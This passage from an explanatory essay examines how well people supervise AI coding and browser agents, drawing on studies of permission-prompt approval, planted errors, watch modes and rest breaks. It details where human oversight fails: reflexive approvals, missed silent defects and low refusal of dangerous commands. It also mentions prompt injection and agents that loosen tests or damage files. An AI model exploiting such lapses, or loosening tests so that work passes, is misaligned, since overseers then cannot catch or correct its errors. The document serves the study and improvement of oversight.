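The developers talked most about reviewing the agent's work afterwards, and how carefully they did it depended on the project. One developer read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another was happy to leave the agent unsupervised on a prototype. Review was hard because they hadn't written the code themselves. When they asked for a correction, the agent might also change something else, so they felt they had to read everything again.

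They therefore took shortcuts. Some assumed the agent had followed the agreed plan, trusted any code that passed its tests, or skimmed a summary of the changes. When they knew little about a subject, they sometimes just trusted the agent. Someone using any of these shortcuts could miss the midnight error in the migration, because the plan was sound, the tests passed, and a summary was unlikely to mention a change the agent had made by accident.

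Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, and people may forget brief glances when they describe their habits. But the researchers studied software engineers because engineers should understand agents' limitations better than people in other professions, so ignorance of the risks is unlikely to explain how little they watched.

### How long agents run

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on far more people. It covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and measures the length of each *turn*, which is roughly the same as a run. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it.

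The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, before falling somewhat. At the peak, about one turn in a thousand lasted 45 minutes or more, so a developer who started 50 turns every working day would have had one about once a month.

A typical turn ends before a vigilance decrement could develop. But short turns can add up to a long session, and a separate Anthropic analysis found that people used Claude Code for an average of 20 hours a week. Turns may also have become longer since January, because Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) promotes leaving newer models to run for hours on large tasks.

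### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

When Anthropic collected the turn data, Claude Code asked users by default to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users who had reached 750 sessions.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that people don't give up oversight as they gain experience. They let the agent work and intervene when something goes wrong instead of approving each step, which suggests some form of active monitoring.

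That may be true of some users, but people often interrupt for reasons that don't require much watching. Anthropic used its own model to classify a sample of 500,000 interruptions:

| Reason for interrupting | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|
| To provide missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
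| The user wanted to take the next step herself | 7% |
| To change the requirements | 5% |

A developer who has been reading her email can still notice that the agent hasn't finished after ten minutes and interrupt it. Only an interruption to correct the agent or add context clearly suggests that she was following the work, and even then she may just have remembered something she forgot to mention. If experienced users' interruptions had the same mix of reasons, they interrupted to correct the agent or add context in about 3% of turns.

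Another weakness of the comparison between new and experienced users is that it included only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published the results had averaged about five a day. These people may have worked differently from the start. Anthropic also acknowledges that they may attempt harder tasks, which would need more human input.

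Above all, the data count the times people stepped in but not the errors they failed to stop, so they give no hit rate.

Agents sometimes get the user's attention by asking a question. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Like a permission prompt, a question means the user doesn't have to notice on her own that she is needed. But questions don't help with errors the agent hasn't detected, because it has no reason to ask about them.

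People may also be less involved when the work is harder. Anthropic looked at agents that other companies had built on its models and estimated that a person had some part in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the model used to classify the actions sometimes classified them as involving a person when they didn't.

### What a 97% approval rate means

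In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and suggested that many click through them by reflex. The approval rate alone can't show this, because if one command in sixty is dangerous, as in the migration example, a perfectly careful developer would approve 98% of prompts.

Anthropic contrasts this with plans, in which the agent outlines its intended work for approval. Users reject 39% of them. People evidently push back on some requests, but they may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach, and there is much less to disagree with in a command that runs the tests.

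Users' settings are better evidence that people want fewer prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks off. Sixty-two percent of users have at some point turned the checks off or told the software to stop asking about shell commands (text commands to the operating system). By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written their own rule to let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any Python program to run, which amounts to allowing almost anything.

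Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated reviewer by default, so it had a reason to emphasize the weaknesses of manual approval. However, outside researchers have found similar problems. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analyzed 290 public reports of agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so, and found that automatic approval was a factor in 80 of them.

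In 31 reports, some of which also involved automatic approval, the prompts gave users too little information for an informed decision. A prompt shows the command but not its effect on the user's files. A request to run a short setup script looks routine even if the script contains harmful code. A developer could read such a prompt with full attention and still approve it, so not every bad approval is a failure of vigilance.

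### Longer tasks and several agents at once

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's research staff use coding agents. Over about six months, more than half of the successful tasks that were estimated to take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. These estimates don't show how long the agent ran or how long anybody watched it.

The figure shows that people still had to steer agents through demanding work. It doesn't show that they were watching, because a researcher could start an agent, leave and return later to redirect it. It also covers only successful tasks, so it leaves out cases in which nobody stepped in and the task failed.

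Many of these researchers have too much agent work to watch continuously. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human labor. Staff who did nothing but watch could have given each hour of agent work only about 19 minutes of undivided attention. More of them were also running four or more agents at once, although the agent count includes *subagents*, which are started by other agents.

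### How people work with browser agents

People watched more closely in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026), a study of browser agents. Twenty people each did 20 tasks with an agent that clicked and typed on websites. Half the tasks were the same for everyone, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000, and the participants chose the rest. They could pause the agent, do some steps themselves and hand control back.

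The researchers used a clustering algorithm to sort the participants into four groups:

| Pattern | When the person intervened | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Rarely or never | The agent usually finished the task |
| Takeover | Rarely, and usually late | The person tended to keep control |
| Hands-on | Often, and relatively late | Control passed back and forth |
| Collaborative | Selectively, and earlier | The person handed control back |

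The algorithm had to produce four groups whatever the data looked like, and with 20 people the groups average only five members. So the patterns are better read as descriptions of how people can share a task than as proof that there are four types of user.

Participants intervened mainly when the agent made an error, did something they didn't want, or couldn't handle a website feature well. Errors included choosing the wrong filter and repeating the same useless action. The agent sometimes did something unwanted because people's instructions were incomplete. For example, some people realized they cared about the brand of toothpaste only when they saw the agent choosing one. The difficult website features included drop-down menus and puzzles meant to keep out bots. A few people also took over in advance to prevent a mistake, especially one they couldn't undo.

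Only some of these interventions depended on detecting an error. An agent stuck on a puzzle stops making progress, which is easy to notice. A person who changes her mind about toothpaste needs to be watching, but she hasn't detected an error.

The tasks were also too short to show whether people can keep this up. The assigned tasks took just under two minutes on average, and those participants chose took about a minute and a half. People who intervened did so in roughly one step in eight, so they often had reason to act. The data don't show whether hands-off users were watching and saw nothing worth correcting, or weren't watching.

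### OpenAI's watch mode

At least one company has tried to make people watch its agent. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, a browser agent that could shop, book tickets and send email. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* says it required close supervision on sensitive sites, including email and financial services. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) says this *watch mode* automatically paused the agent when the user became inactive or left the page.

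Watch mode could check that a person was present but not that she was paying attention, since she could keep the page open and touch the mouse occasionally while thinking about something else. The airline pilots in Casner and Schooler's simulator sat in front of their instruments and still missed a quarter of their callouts. Watch mode also forced people to monitor, which Hancock blames for the decrement, though many tasks would have ended too soon for one to appear.

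The agent's errors in testing were a good reason to keep a person nearby. When OpenAI tested it without safeguards on 100 typical tasks, it made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. The user could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were harder to reverse or potentially severe, including emailing the wrong person and setting a medication reminder for the wrong date.

OpenAI relied mainly on confirmation prompts to reduce this risk, and estimated that they cut it by about 90%. In a separate test of 607 risky tasks, the agent asked for confirmation in an average of 92% of the cases that required it. This figure doesn't measure how often a user would notice that the email had the wrong address. OpenAI gives no comparable figure for watch mode in its discussion of these mistakes.

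Operator's successor, ChatGPT agent, also paused when the user became inactive, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own computer*. By September 2026, OpenAI's help page for *ChatGPT agent* said the product was no longer available and that the Operator website had closed. The page directs users to ChatGPT Work and a cloud browser but doesn't say whether either has a watch mode.

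Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, may still have a similar rule. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* says the browser's agent will pause on certain sensitive sites to make sure the user is watching, but that launch announcement doesn't show how Atlas works now. The products that introduced watch mode are no longer available, and it is unclear whether any current OpenAI agent still requires a person to watch.

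Some critics thought Atlas depended too much on its users. The software developer Simon Willison worried about *prompt injection*, in which a web page contains instructions meant to hijack the agent. He wrote that the main defense seemed to be expecting the user to watch the agent carefully at all times.

### How agent supervision compares with a radar watch

Each of the three points at which a person can catch an agent's error differs from a radar watch in its own way. The table's numbers for the radar watch come from Mackworth's clock. Several of the entries for agents are judgments rather than measurements.

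| Feature | Radar watch | Permission prompts | Real-time monitoring | Post hoc review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event rate | 60 a minute on the clock | From none to hundreds a session | About 5 a minute for one browser agent | The reviewer decides |
| Prevalence | About 1% on the clock | Unknown | Unknown, probably low | Unknown |
| Memory load | Low: what a signal looks like | Moderate: what the command could affect | High: the plan and earlier actions | High, but she can compare edits side by side |
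| Clarity of the signal | Known in advance, but brief and faint | She can see the command, but often not its effects | She doesn't know what form an error will take | The same, though tests reveal some errors |
| Who sets the pace | The display | The user, since the agent waits | The agent, unless she stops it | The reviewer |
| Can she reread the record? | No | Yes, before she answers | Yes | Yes |
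| Can she undo the harm? | Often not | She can prevent it | Sometimes | Sometimes, but the harm has had longer to spread |

In the study by Guo and colleagues, a browser agent took between 4.6 and 5.1 actions per minute of working time. That event rate is close to the invented rate for the migration and far below the 24 events a minute at which Parasuraman and Davies expected sensitivity to decline. But a person watching five such agents would face about 25 actions a minute.

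Even one agent could be demanding to watch, because an action takes longer to judge than a tone or a flash of light. In the airport study by Meuter and Lacherez, screeners' detection fell during a session when they examined more than 5.4 images a minute. Agent actions differ from X-ray images, so the similarity between their rates may mean little, but a slow event rate doesn't guarantee a light workload.

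Nobody has measured what share of agents' actions in ordinary use are errors. OpenAI's test of Operator, which found 13 errors in 100 tasks, allows a rough estimate. If the tasks took about seven actions each, as in the study by Guo and colleagues, about 2% of actions were errors. This estimate combines data from two different agents, and OpenAI ran its test without safeguards on a model from early 2025. Newer agents may well make fewer errors, which would make each one easier to miss.

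A bigger difference is that a supervisor has to keep a long log in mind, while a radar operator has to remember only what a blip looks like. That might reduce the supervisor's sensitivity, as having to remember a standard did in Parasuraman's fast tasks, but those tasks used sounds and lights, which are much simpler than code.

A person supervising a coding agent has one great advantage over a radar operator, because the log is still there after her attention lapses. If she doesn't notice the agent loosening a test at minute 95, she can still find the change at minute 110. But this only helps if something prompts her to go back, and a silent defect gives her no reason to.

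Whether the delay matters depends on what the agent did. In the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user had recovered, the damage was easy to fix in 31%, took substantial effort to fix in 29%, and was at least partly beyond repair in 40%. These shares surely overstate the danger of an ordinary mistake, because people rarely publish a report about a file they restored in a minute.

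Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That estimate covers many kinds of agent, so it may not apply to a code migration. If it did, about four of the agent's 480 actions would be irreversible, though most would probably be harmless.

Where the reports by Zhong and colleagues allowed a judgment, 83% of users noticed the harm at once, 10% noticed later and 8% never did. The last figure is probably too low, because people who never notice a harm usually don't report it. The cases in that group came from security researchers. The 83% also includes obvious disasters, such as an agent erasing a whole drive, so it is a poor guide to how often people notice a subtle error in code.

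### Which kinds of supervision are vigilance tasks?

In a vigilance task like Mackworth's clock, a person has to pay attention for a long time to notice infrequent signals that come without warning. Real-time monitoring of a long run fits that definition. It requires more memory than the clock does, and lapses matter less, but the developer still has to keep watching with little reason to expect anything at a particular moment. Watch mode made supervision this kind of task on sensitive sites, at least when the agent worked there for long.

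Reviewing an agent's run after it ends is similar to reading mammograms in that the reviewer sets her own pace. A long review still requires sustained attention, so she could become worse at detecting problems as it goes on. A quick look at the test results is too short to be a vigilance task.

Answering a single permission prompt requires no vigilance, but answering a long series of prompts that are nearly always safe is more like screening baggage. As the session goes on, the user could become less willing to refuse a command, or more likely to approve one by habit without reading it.

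People who glance at the log occasionally, or return when the agent asks a question, aren't keeping a vigil, because they don't need to stay attentive between checks. They do have to decide how often to check, which is the problem Moray described. When they return, they may also face the out-of-the-loop problem of working out what the agent has done. Setting limits and agreeing on a plan happen before the run, so they involve no watching.

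With full auto-approval, the user gets no permission prompts. She may follow the log closely, glance at it every few minutes, or not return until the agent has finished. A vigilance decrement is possible in the first case but not in the last. A quarter of Claude Code sessions start with permission checks off, but Anthropic's figures don't show how many of them fall into each case.

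## Does detection fall as an agent session goes on?

Researchers can measure a supervisor's hit rate, which usage records don't show, by planting errors and recording whether the supervisor catches them. Anthropic has done this with permission prompts, and people caught fewer of the errors later in the session. Researchers at the National University of Singapore and MIT have done it with finished code, and people caught more of them later in the session.

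### One dangerous command per session

In August 2026, Anthropic described an experiment with 1,053 paid testers recruited by a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked with an agent in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because the command existed only in the prompt.

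Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer, a model that approves or blocks each action in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). It blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed six that testers refused.

The model reviewer's block rate stayed flat as sessions went on. This is some evidence that the late commands weren't simply harder to recognize, although a model and a person may find different commands hard.

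The testers' low starting refusal rate accounts for more of the misses than the later decline does. If they had refused 17% of the dangerous commands throughout, 179 of them would have refused instead of 143, preventing 36 of the 910 misses, or about 4%. At these rates, a developer who was as alert at the sixtieth prompt as at the first would still approve about five in six dangerous commands.

### Who reaches the fiftieth prompt?

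Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the experiment compares different people instead of tracking each person's detection over time. The comparison is fair only if the people who saw the command early were similar to those who saw it late. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the command's position at random.

Suppose half the testers are careful and refuse 30% of dangerous commands, while the other half are careless and refuse 5%. Early in the session, the average is 17.5%. If the careful testers work slowly and finish before their fiftieth prompt, only the careless ones are left, and the average falls to 5% even though no tester's refusal rate has changed. Placing the dangerous command at a random position wouldn't fully solve this if some testers finished before they reached the prompt assigned to them.

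Anthropic also doesn't give the number of testers behind each rate. If every tester was in either the 17% group or the later 5% group, the later group had about 300 testers, and chance could not plausibly explain the difference. But there may have been a middle group, and the later group may have been much smaller. If it had 40 testers, a 5% rate would mean two refusals, and the true rate could be as high as 17%.

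Position in the session is counted in prompts rather than minutes, so the result is hard to compare with Mackworth's clock test. Fifty prompts might take ten minutes or an afternoon, depending on the agent and the task.

The testers also didn't own the code. Someone who knows she is in a test environment may approve a command that would wipe the disk because she has nothing on it to lose. This probably lowered the refusal rate throughout. It may also have steepened the decline, if people with no stake in a project lose interest in it faster.

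Anthropic used the result to justify replacing most prompts with its automated reviewer by default, so poor human performance supported a decision it wanted to make. The numbers may still be right, but the announcement omits details that a scientific paper would normally include, such as the group sizes.

Independent comment has been limited. Willison wrote the next day that he accepted the case for using the reviewer instead of constant approvals, because people who have to click "OK" every few steps won't stay careful. He asked for independent confirmation of a separate claim about how well the reviewer resists prompt injection. As of early October 2026, no outside researchers appear to have repeated the human experiment or published a critique of its method.

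### The missing false alarms

Even if every tester did become less likely to refuse the dangerous command, the result wouldn't show why. Anthropic reports only how often testers refused the dangerous command (hits), not how often they refused harmless ones (false alarms).

The 3% of prompts that people refuse in ordinary use can serve as the false-alarm rate. The table gives d′ and c for three ways the testers might have changed.

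| | Dangerous commands refused | Harmless commands refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the session | 17% | 3% | 0.93 | 1.42 |
| Late, if harmless refusals stay the same | 5% | 3% | 0.24 | 1.76 |
| Late, if harmless refusals fall to 0.5% | 5% | 0.5% | 0.93 | 2.11 |
| Late, if testers only read fewer prompts | 5% | 0.9% | 0.73 | 2.01 |

In the second row, the testers have lost most of their ability to tell dangerous commands from harmless ones. In the third row, this ability is unchanged, but they have become much less willing to refuse any command.

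The last row shows the effect lapses would have. Suppose a tester refuses 85% of dangerous commands and 15% of harmless ones when she reads the prompt, and reflexively approves any prompt she doesn't read. If she reads one prompt in five early on and one in 17 later, the share of dangerous commands she refuses falls from 17% to 5%. Her d′ also appears to fall, even though she judges the prompts she reads as well as before.

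The late d′ depends heavily on the borrowed figure. If testers refused 7% of harmless prompts throughout, it would be slightly below zero, meaning they refused harmless commands more often than the dangerous one. People also refuse harmless commands for reasons unrelated to danger, such as wanting the agent to try something else. The testers' own refusals of harmless commands would be a much better guide, and dozens of ordinary prompts in many sessions would have given the vendor plenty of data.

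The automated reviewer's score also doesn't count safe commands blocked by mistake. A reviewer that blocked every command would score 100% on dangerous ones and be useless. Anthropic says that about 10% of sessions at one customer included a block, but this doesn't show how many of the blocks were correct.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests monitoring whether people disagree with an agent less often over time. A decline could mean that the supervisor is paying less attention or that the agent is making fewer mistakes. Showing the supervisor a mix of planted errors and actions known to be harmless could distinguish the two. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) uses planted errors to study the sensitivity and criterion of overseers of AI work, but its overseers are language models.

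A signal is also harder to define outside an experiment. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) found only moderate agreement among people who judged the risk of 125 agent actions. Anthropic avoided this problem by choosing clearly dangerous commands, so its test provides little evidence about commands on which careful developers would disagree.

### People who refused more often

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an independent experiment that measured both hits and false alarms. People from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were necessary for its tasks. The other seven, such as reading the user's private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond them.

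In the version where people approved every action, 34 participants blocked 59.6% of the excessive actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. These averages give a d′ of about 1.8, roughly twice the early estimate for Anthropic's testers. The participants spent about eight seconds on each decision, which isn't especially slow.

Excessive actions made up 39% of what Yan's participants saw. For an Anthropic tester who had already answered 50 prompts, the single dangerous command was at most 2% of the total. The low-prevalence effect could therefore explain much of the difference. But Yan's participants also read plain descriptions instead of shell commands, and they had just answered questions about when an assistant should spend money, delete things or read private data.

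Yan designed the study to compare permission systems, not early and late decisions. A session of 18 decisions over about 11 minutes would also be short for testing whether detection declines.

### Silent defects in finished code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied post hoc review. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each completed six small programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two it had a blatant defect, which made the automatic checks fail, and in the other two it had a silent defect, which they did not catch. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

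In one task, for example, the agent wrote code to add up gym members' charges and refunds. The code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The checks didn't cover this, but anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen that the total wasn't zero.

The tasks came in two rounds of three, with one of each kind per round. After the first round, participants saw which of their solutions were correct. They fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round (27.8%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51.4%).

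The researchers traced how far people got towards finding each silent defect:

| Step reached | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required checks | 92% | 91% |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 50% | 63% |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 42% | 57% |
| Recognized the defect | 31% | 54% |
| Fixed it, by any route | 28% | 51% |

People seem to have checked better in the second round, though they didn't check more often. Fewer also failed to understand evidence of the defect once it was on their screens: four of 15 people in the first round, compared with one of 20 in the second.

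This is the opposite of a vigilance decrement, even though physiological measures suggested that arousal fell gradually during the session. The silent-defect tasks took about eight minutes on average, so if the others were similar, the six tasks lasted most of an hour, which is long enough for detection to decline on Mackworth's clock. But each task began with new instructions and required the participant to act, so nobody spent the hour just watching.

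The feedback between rounds may have caused the improvement. One participant said that failing a task he thought he had passed made him suspect a trap. Practice could also explain it, and so could the order of the three kinds of task, which was the same in both rounds. Someone who learned that her second solution was faulty would meet the next silent defect in the same place.

Most people who missed a defect did not realize it. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five, and average confidence barely changed after they saw their results. Time spent was a better indicator of a miss. People spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, though finding a defect also creates work.

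Fix rates for the silent defects also rose with programming skill, from 17% among beginners to 39% among intermediate programmers and 57% among advanced programmers. Experience with agents made no measurable difference. Fix rates varied more by defect than by skill. People fixed the refund error 75% of the time, but they fixed an error that merged back-to-back gym classes into one only 8% of the time.

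This study gives no false-alarm rate either, so people may have become better at spotting defects in the second round or just more suspicious of all the agent's code.

### After a visible failure

In the same experiment, people fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks (50%) when it came directly after a blatant one, but in 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came in between. A single success may have been enough to restore their trust in the agent.

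The evidence for this is thin. Only six people had the correct task in between, and even if their 11 tasks are treated as independent, the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 40%. The two groups also had different mixes of tasks, although the difference remained statistically significant when the researchers adjusted for task difficulty.

The position of the task could also matter. When a correct task came in between, the silent defect was always last in the round, when people might have been tired or in a hurry. In the other group, it was either second or last.

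People fixed about the same share of silent defects whether these came before or after the blatant one, so seeing a visible failure also didn't help overall. If failures make people more careful only until the next success, the benefit would be easy to miss in that average. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive, which seems fair.

### What developers notice in themselves

Developers also describe becoming less careful, usually over weeks or months of using agents. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 31.8% said they watched an agent less closely once it had performed reliably several times.

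One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but the requests were all similar. "So after that, I stopped caring," the person said. Another said they had three hours to deliver some work, so they generated the code, tested it and shipped it without reading it. The deadline caused that careless review, which could happen in the first minute of a session.

One interviewee became more cautious after reading horror stories about agents, and 76.6% of survey respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands, which suggests that people don't always keep up this scrutiny through a long series of prompts, although the testers were a different group with less at stake.

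Surveys like this one depend on people noticing and admitting their own lapses. The participants also volunteered, and people with strong opinions about permissions may have been more likely to do so. The study is good evidence that many developers feel they have grown careless, but it can't show how many dangerous requests they now approve.

*I'm Not Reading All of That* (Catalan, Monderin and colleagues, 2026) reports that engagement fell within a single task. Four software engineers used a coding agent to write a script that copied data between spreadsheets. All four paid close attention while the agent was planning, but two looked around the room once it began writing and running code. One, faced with a screen full of text, made the remark that became the paper's title.

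After the agent finished, the engineers mostly checked the spreadsheet and ignored the code. None could later say how many functions the script contained, and only two could summarize the first one.

This study is weak evidence of a decrement. The agent needed the engineers' input during planning but not while it was writing code, so they may have been responding to what each stage required rather than tiring. The study also had no planted errors. A person can review code well without remembering the number of functions, and it may be sensible to look away from an agent that will soon produce a checkable result.

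### Supervising a browser agent

No comparable experiment seems to have measured whether people catch fewer of a browser agent's errors as a session goes on. The closest is *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which had people supervise OpenAI's Operator on websites containing *dark patterns*, designs that push users towards choices they might not want, such as a pre-ticked box agreeing to share their data.

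The study covered 16 kinds of dark pattern. Supervised agents avoided ten of them more often than people who did the tasks themselves, and two less often. Both always avoided the other four. Avoidance of pre-ticked boxes rose from 33% to 80% with supervised agents. Supervisors often succeeded by stopping the agent when it did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them, even if they hadn't noticed the dark pattern.

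Between such moments, they tended to accept the agent's choices without much thought. Several looked only at the item or browser tab the agent had chosen. This narrow focus comes from following the agent's path, so it could occur in the first minute and needn't worsen with time.

However, unlike the testers who approved dangerous shell commands, the supervisors almost always examined the agent's action when it asked for confirmation, for example before placing an order. An order is easy to understand. Operator also probably asked much less often than a coding agent does, so the supervisors may not have learned to approve its requests by habit.

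In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a study of 12 people checking a computer-use agent's work, high confidence also accompanied misses. Participants found errors faster with a redesigned display of the agent's steps, but those who missed an error with the new display were more confident that the agent had been right.

### Minutes, prompts and trust

As in the studies of other automation, an agent's record of success usually grows with the time a supervisor has spent watching it. So does the number of similar prompts she has answered.

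Repeated prompts could cause *habituation*, a weakening response to something that keeps recurring. If so, the number of prompts should matter more than the hours spent supervising, and a prompt that looked different might regain the supervisor's attention.

Anthropic's experiment can't separate habituation from time on the task or learned trust, because a tester who had answered 50 prompts had also worked longer and probably seen the agent succeed more often. The company favors habituation. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the problem "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. But "fatigue" can mean either tiredness or habit, which need different remedies.

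*Oversight Has a Capacity* models each routine prompt as using up some of a reviewer's limited attention. In its example, a system that sends a reviewer 500 actions a day can be less safe than one that sends five, because the routine requests leave too little attention for a dangerous one. This resembles the depleted-resources account of the vigilance decrement. But the paper didn't test the model on people, so it can't show that attention actually runs out this way.

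The coding experiment points more towards trust. Time alone can't explain why people did better in the second round, and the possible drop after one correct task came too soon for exhaustion to be a likely cause. The survey fits either trust or habituation, since carelessness that builds up over months can't come mainly from the length of any one session.

Researchers could separate time from habituation by giving one group 50 prompts in half an hour and another the same 50 over three hours, with the dangerous command at the same position in the sequence. To test trust, they could have the agent make an obvious mistake shortly before that command for half of each group. They would also need to record refusals of harmless commands.

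Even that experiment would cover only permission prompts. Nobody appears to have tested the kind of supervision most like Mackworth's clock task by having a person follow an agent's log for two hours and planting errors at known times. It is still unknown whether the developer with the two-hour migration would catch fewer errors in the second hour than in the first.

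## Do breaks, shorter watches and shared watches restore detection?

If the developer's attention declines during the two-hour migration, she could watch for less time by taking breaks or sharing the job. A half-hour break restored the performance of Mackworth's watchers. Later experiments suggest that much shorter breaks can also help, at least when people know how long the break will last and have nothing to monitor during it. Someone waiting for an agent usually doesn't know how long the wait will last and still has to monitor the agent.

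### Half-hour turns

Mackworth's results suggest that two people should take turns at a radar screen, half an hour on and half an hour off. Suppose a watcher catches 85% of signals in her first half-hour, 75% in her second, 74% in her third and 73% in her fourth, roughly following the shape of Mackworth's curve. She averages 77% over the two hours. Two people who alternate would average 85% if they recovered fully in each break, and so miss about a third fewer signals, but their employer would have to pay two people to keep one on watch.

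Turns of this length don't remove the decline. Hemmerich and colleagues note that detection on the clock test fell most steeply in the first 30 minutes, so each watcher would go through that drop on every turn. Shorter turns should help, but they also mean more handovers. The extra handovers matter little for radar, because the next person only has to know what a blip looks like.

A break can also restore speed. Klein and Feltmate describe an early study in which people responded more and more slowly during a watch of 40 to 50 minutes, then improved after an interruption at 40 minutes.

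### Rest or a change of task

*Rest is best* (Helton and Russell, 2015) tested whether people need rest or only a change of task. In the larger of its two experiments, 521 students watched small ovals flash on a screen 50 times a minute and pressed a key when one appeared slightly farther from the center than usual. After three and a half minutes, most of them stopped for 106 seconds. Some rested while the screen showed how much time was left, and others did one of three other tasks. The remaining students kept watching the ovals.

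The table compares performance just before and just after those 106 seconds. A′ is the measure of sensitivity described earlier.

| Activity during the 106 seconds | Change in A′ | Change in response time |
|---|---|---|
| Rest with a countdown | +0.053 | 12 ms faster |
| Remembering letters | +0.024 | 4 ms slower |
| Watching for a particular letter | +0.004 | 25 ms slower |
| Remembering the positions of dots | −0.011 | 18 ms slower |
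| Watching ovals as before | −0.043 | 41 ms slower |

Rest raised A′ by about half a standard deviation, bringing people back to at least their starting level. None of the three alternative tasks changed A′ significantly. Because A′ can change when only the response criterion changes, rest may have made people more willing to respond, or less prone to lapses, without making the ovals easier to tell apart.

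The experiment gives little evidence of how long the benefit lasts, because the students worked for only another 106 seconds after the break. It also used a very fast task that wears people down within minutes, so a rest that restores detection after three minutes of decline might not restore it after an hour.

Helton and Russell took the ranking as support for the theory that watching depletes resources, since a task that uses different resources should allow more recovery. They had predicted that rest would come first, remembering letters second and uninterrupted watching last, with the other two tasks in either order. Only 2 of the 120 possible rankings fit that prediction, but almost any theory would predict rest first and uninterrupted watching last. With those two positions fixed, only six rankings are possible, and a random one would fit a third of the time. In a 2017 follow-up, they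 compared six conditions, including easier and harder memory tasks. Rest again came first and uninterrupted watching last, and the full ranking matched one of the two they had predicted. With first and last place fixed, a random ranking would match one time in 12, so the follow-up is better evidence for their theory.

Other researchers have found less difference between rest and a change of task. In *Short Interventions During Sustained Attention Tasks Preserve Performance Without Reducing Mind-Wandering* (2025), Chen, Stocco and Yamasaki had 45 students press a key for every digit except 3. Halfway through, some spent three minutes watching a film of landscapes, some spent three minutes on a different demanding task, and some had no break. Accuracy fell significantly only in the group without a break. The benefit over no break was barely statistically significant for switching tasks (p =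 0.04) and not significant for rest (p = 0.10). The groups, of 13 to 17 people each, were too small to show which is better. Chen and colleagues interpret an earlier comparison, Ralph, Onderwater and colleagues' *Disrupting monotony while increasing demand* (2016), as showing that both rest and switching tasks help.

The benefit in this experiment lasted longer than Helton and Russell could have detected, since the second half of the task took about 11 minutes. But the students' minds wandered increasingly during the session, and neither kind of break prevented it. A developer could therefore catch errors as well after a break as she did before, even if her mind wanders more.

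In *Restoration of Attention by Rest in a Multitasking World*, Schumann and colleagues argue that current research can't answer fundamental questions about rest, despite the number of published papers. One reason is that people watching for rare signals respond only once or twice a minute, which makes a modest benefit hard to measure.

### Breaks of a few seconds

In 2011, Atsunori Ariga and Alejandro Lleras reported that people might need only very short breaks. Their participants memorized some digits, then compared the lengths of lines on a screen. For one group, a digit occasionally interrupted the lines, and they pressed a key to indicate whether it was one they had memorized. Each interruption took two to three seconds, according to an account in The American Scholar, and this group did as well after 40 minutes as after ten.

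The University of Illinois' *Give Me a Break* (2011) reports that the study had 84 participants in four groups, and that performance clearly dropped in every group except the one given breaks. It describes two breaks in about an hour, while The American Scholar describes three in 40 minutes. One of the declining groups had also memorized the digits but had to recall them only at the end, so having something else in mind wasn't enough to prevent the drop.

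Two or three seconds is too short to replenish much. Ariga and Lleras proposed instead that a goal fades when a person holds it in mind continuously, much as people stop noticing a constant sound. Setting the goal aside briefly and returning to it would refresh it.

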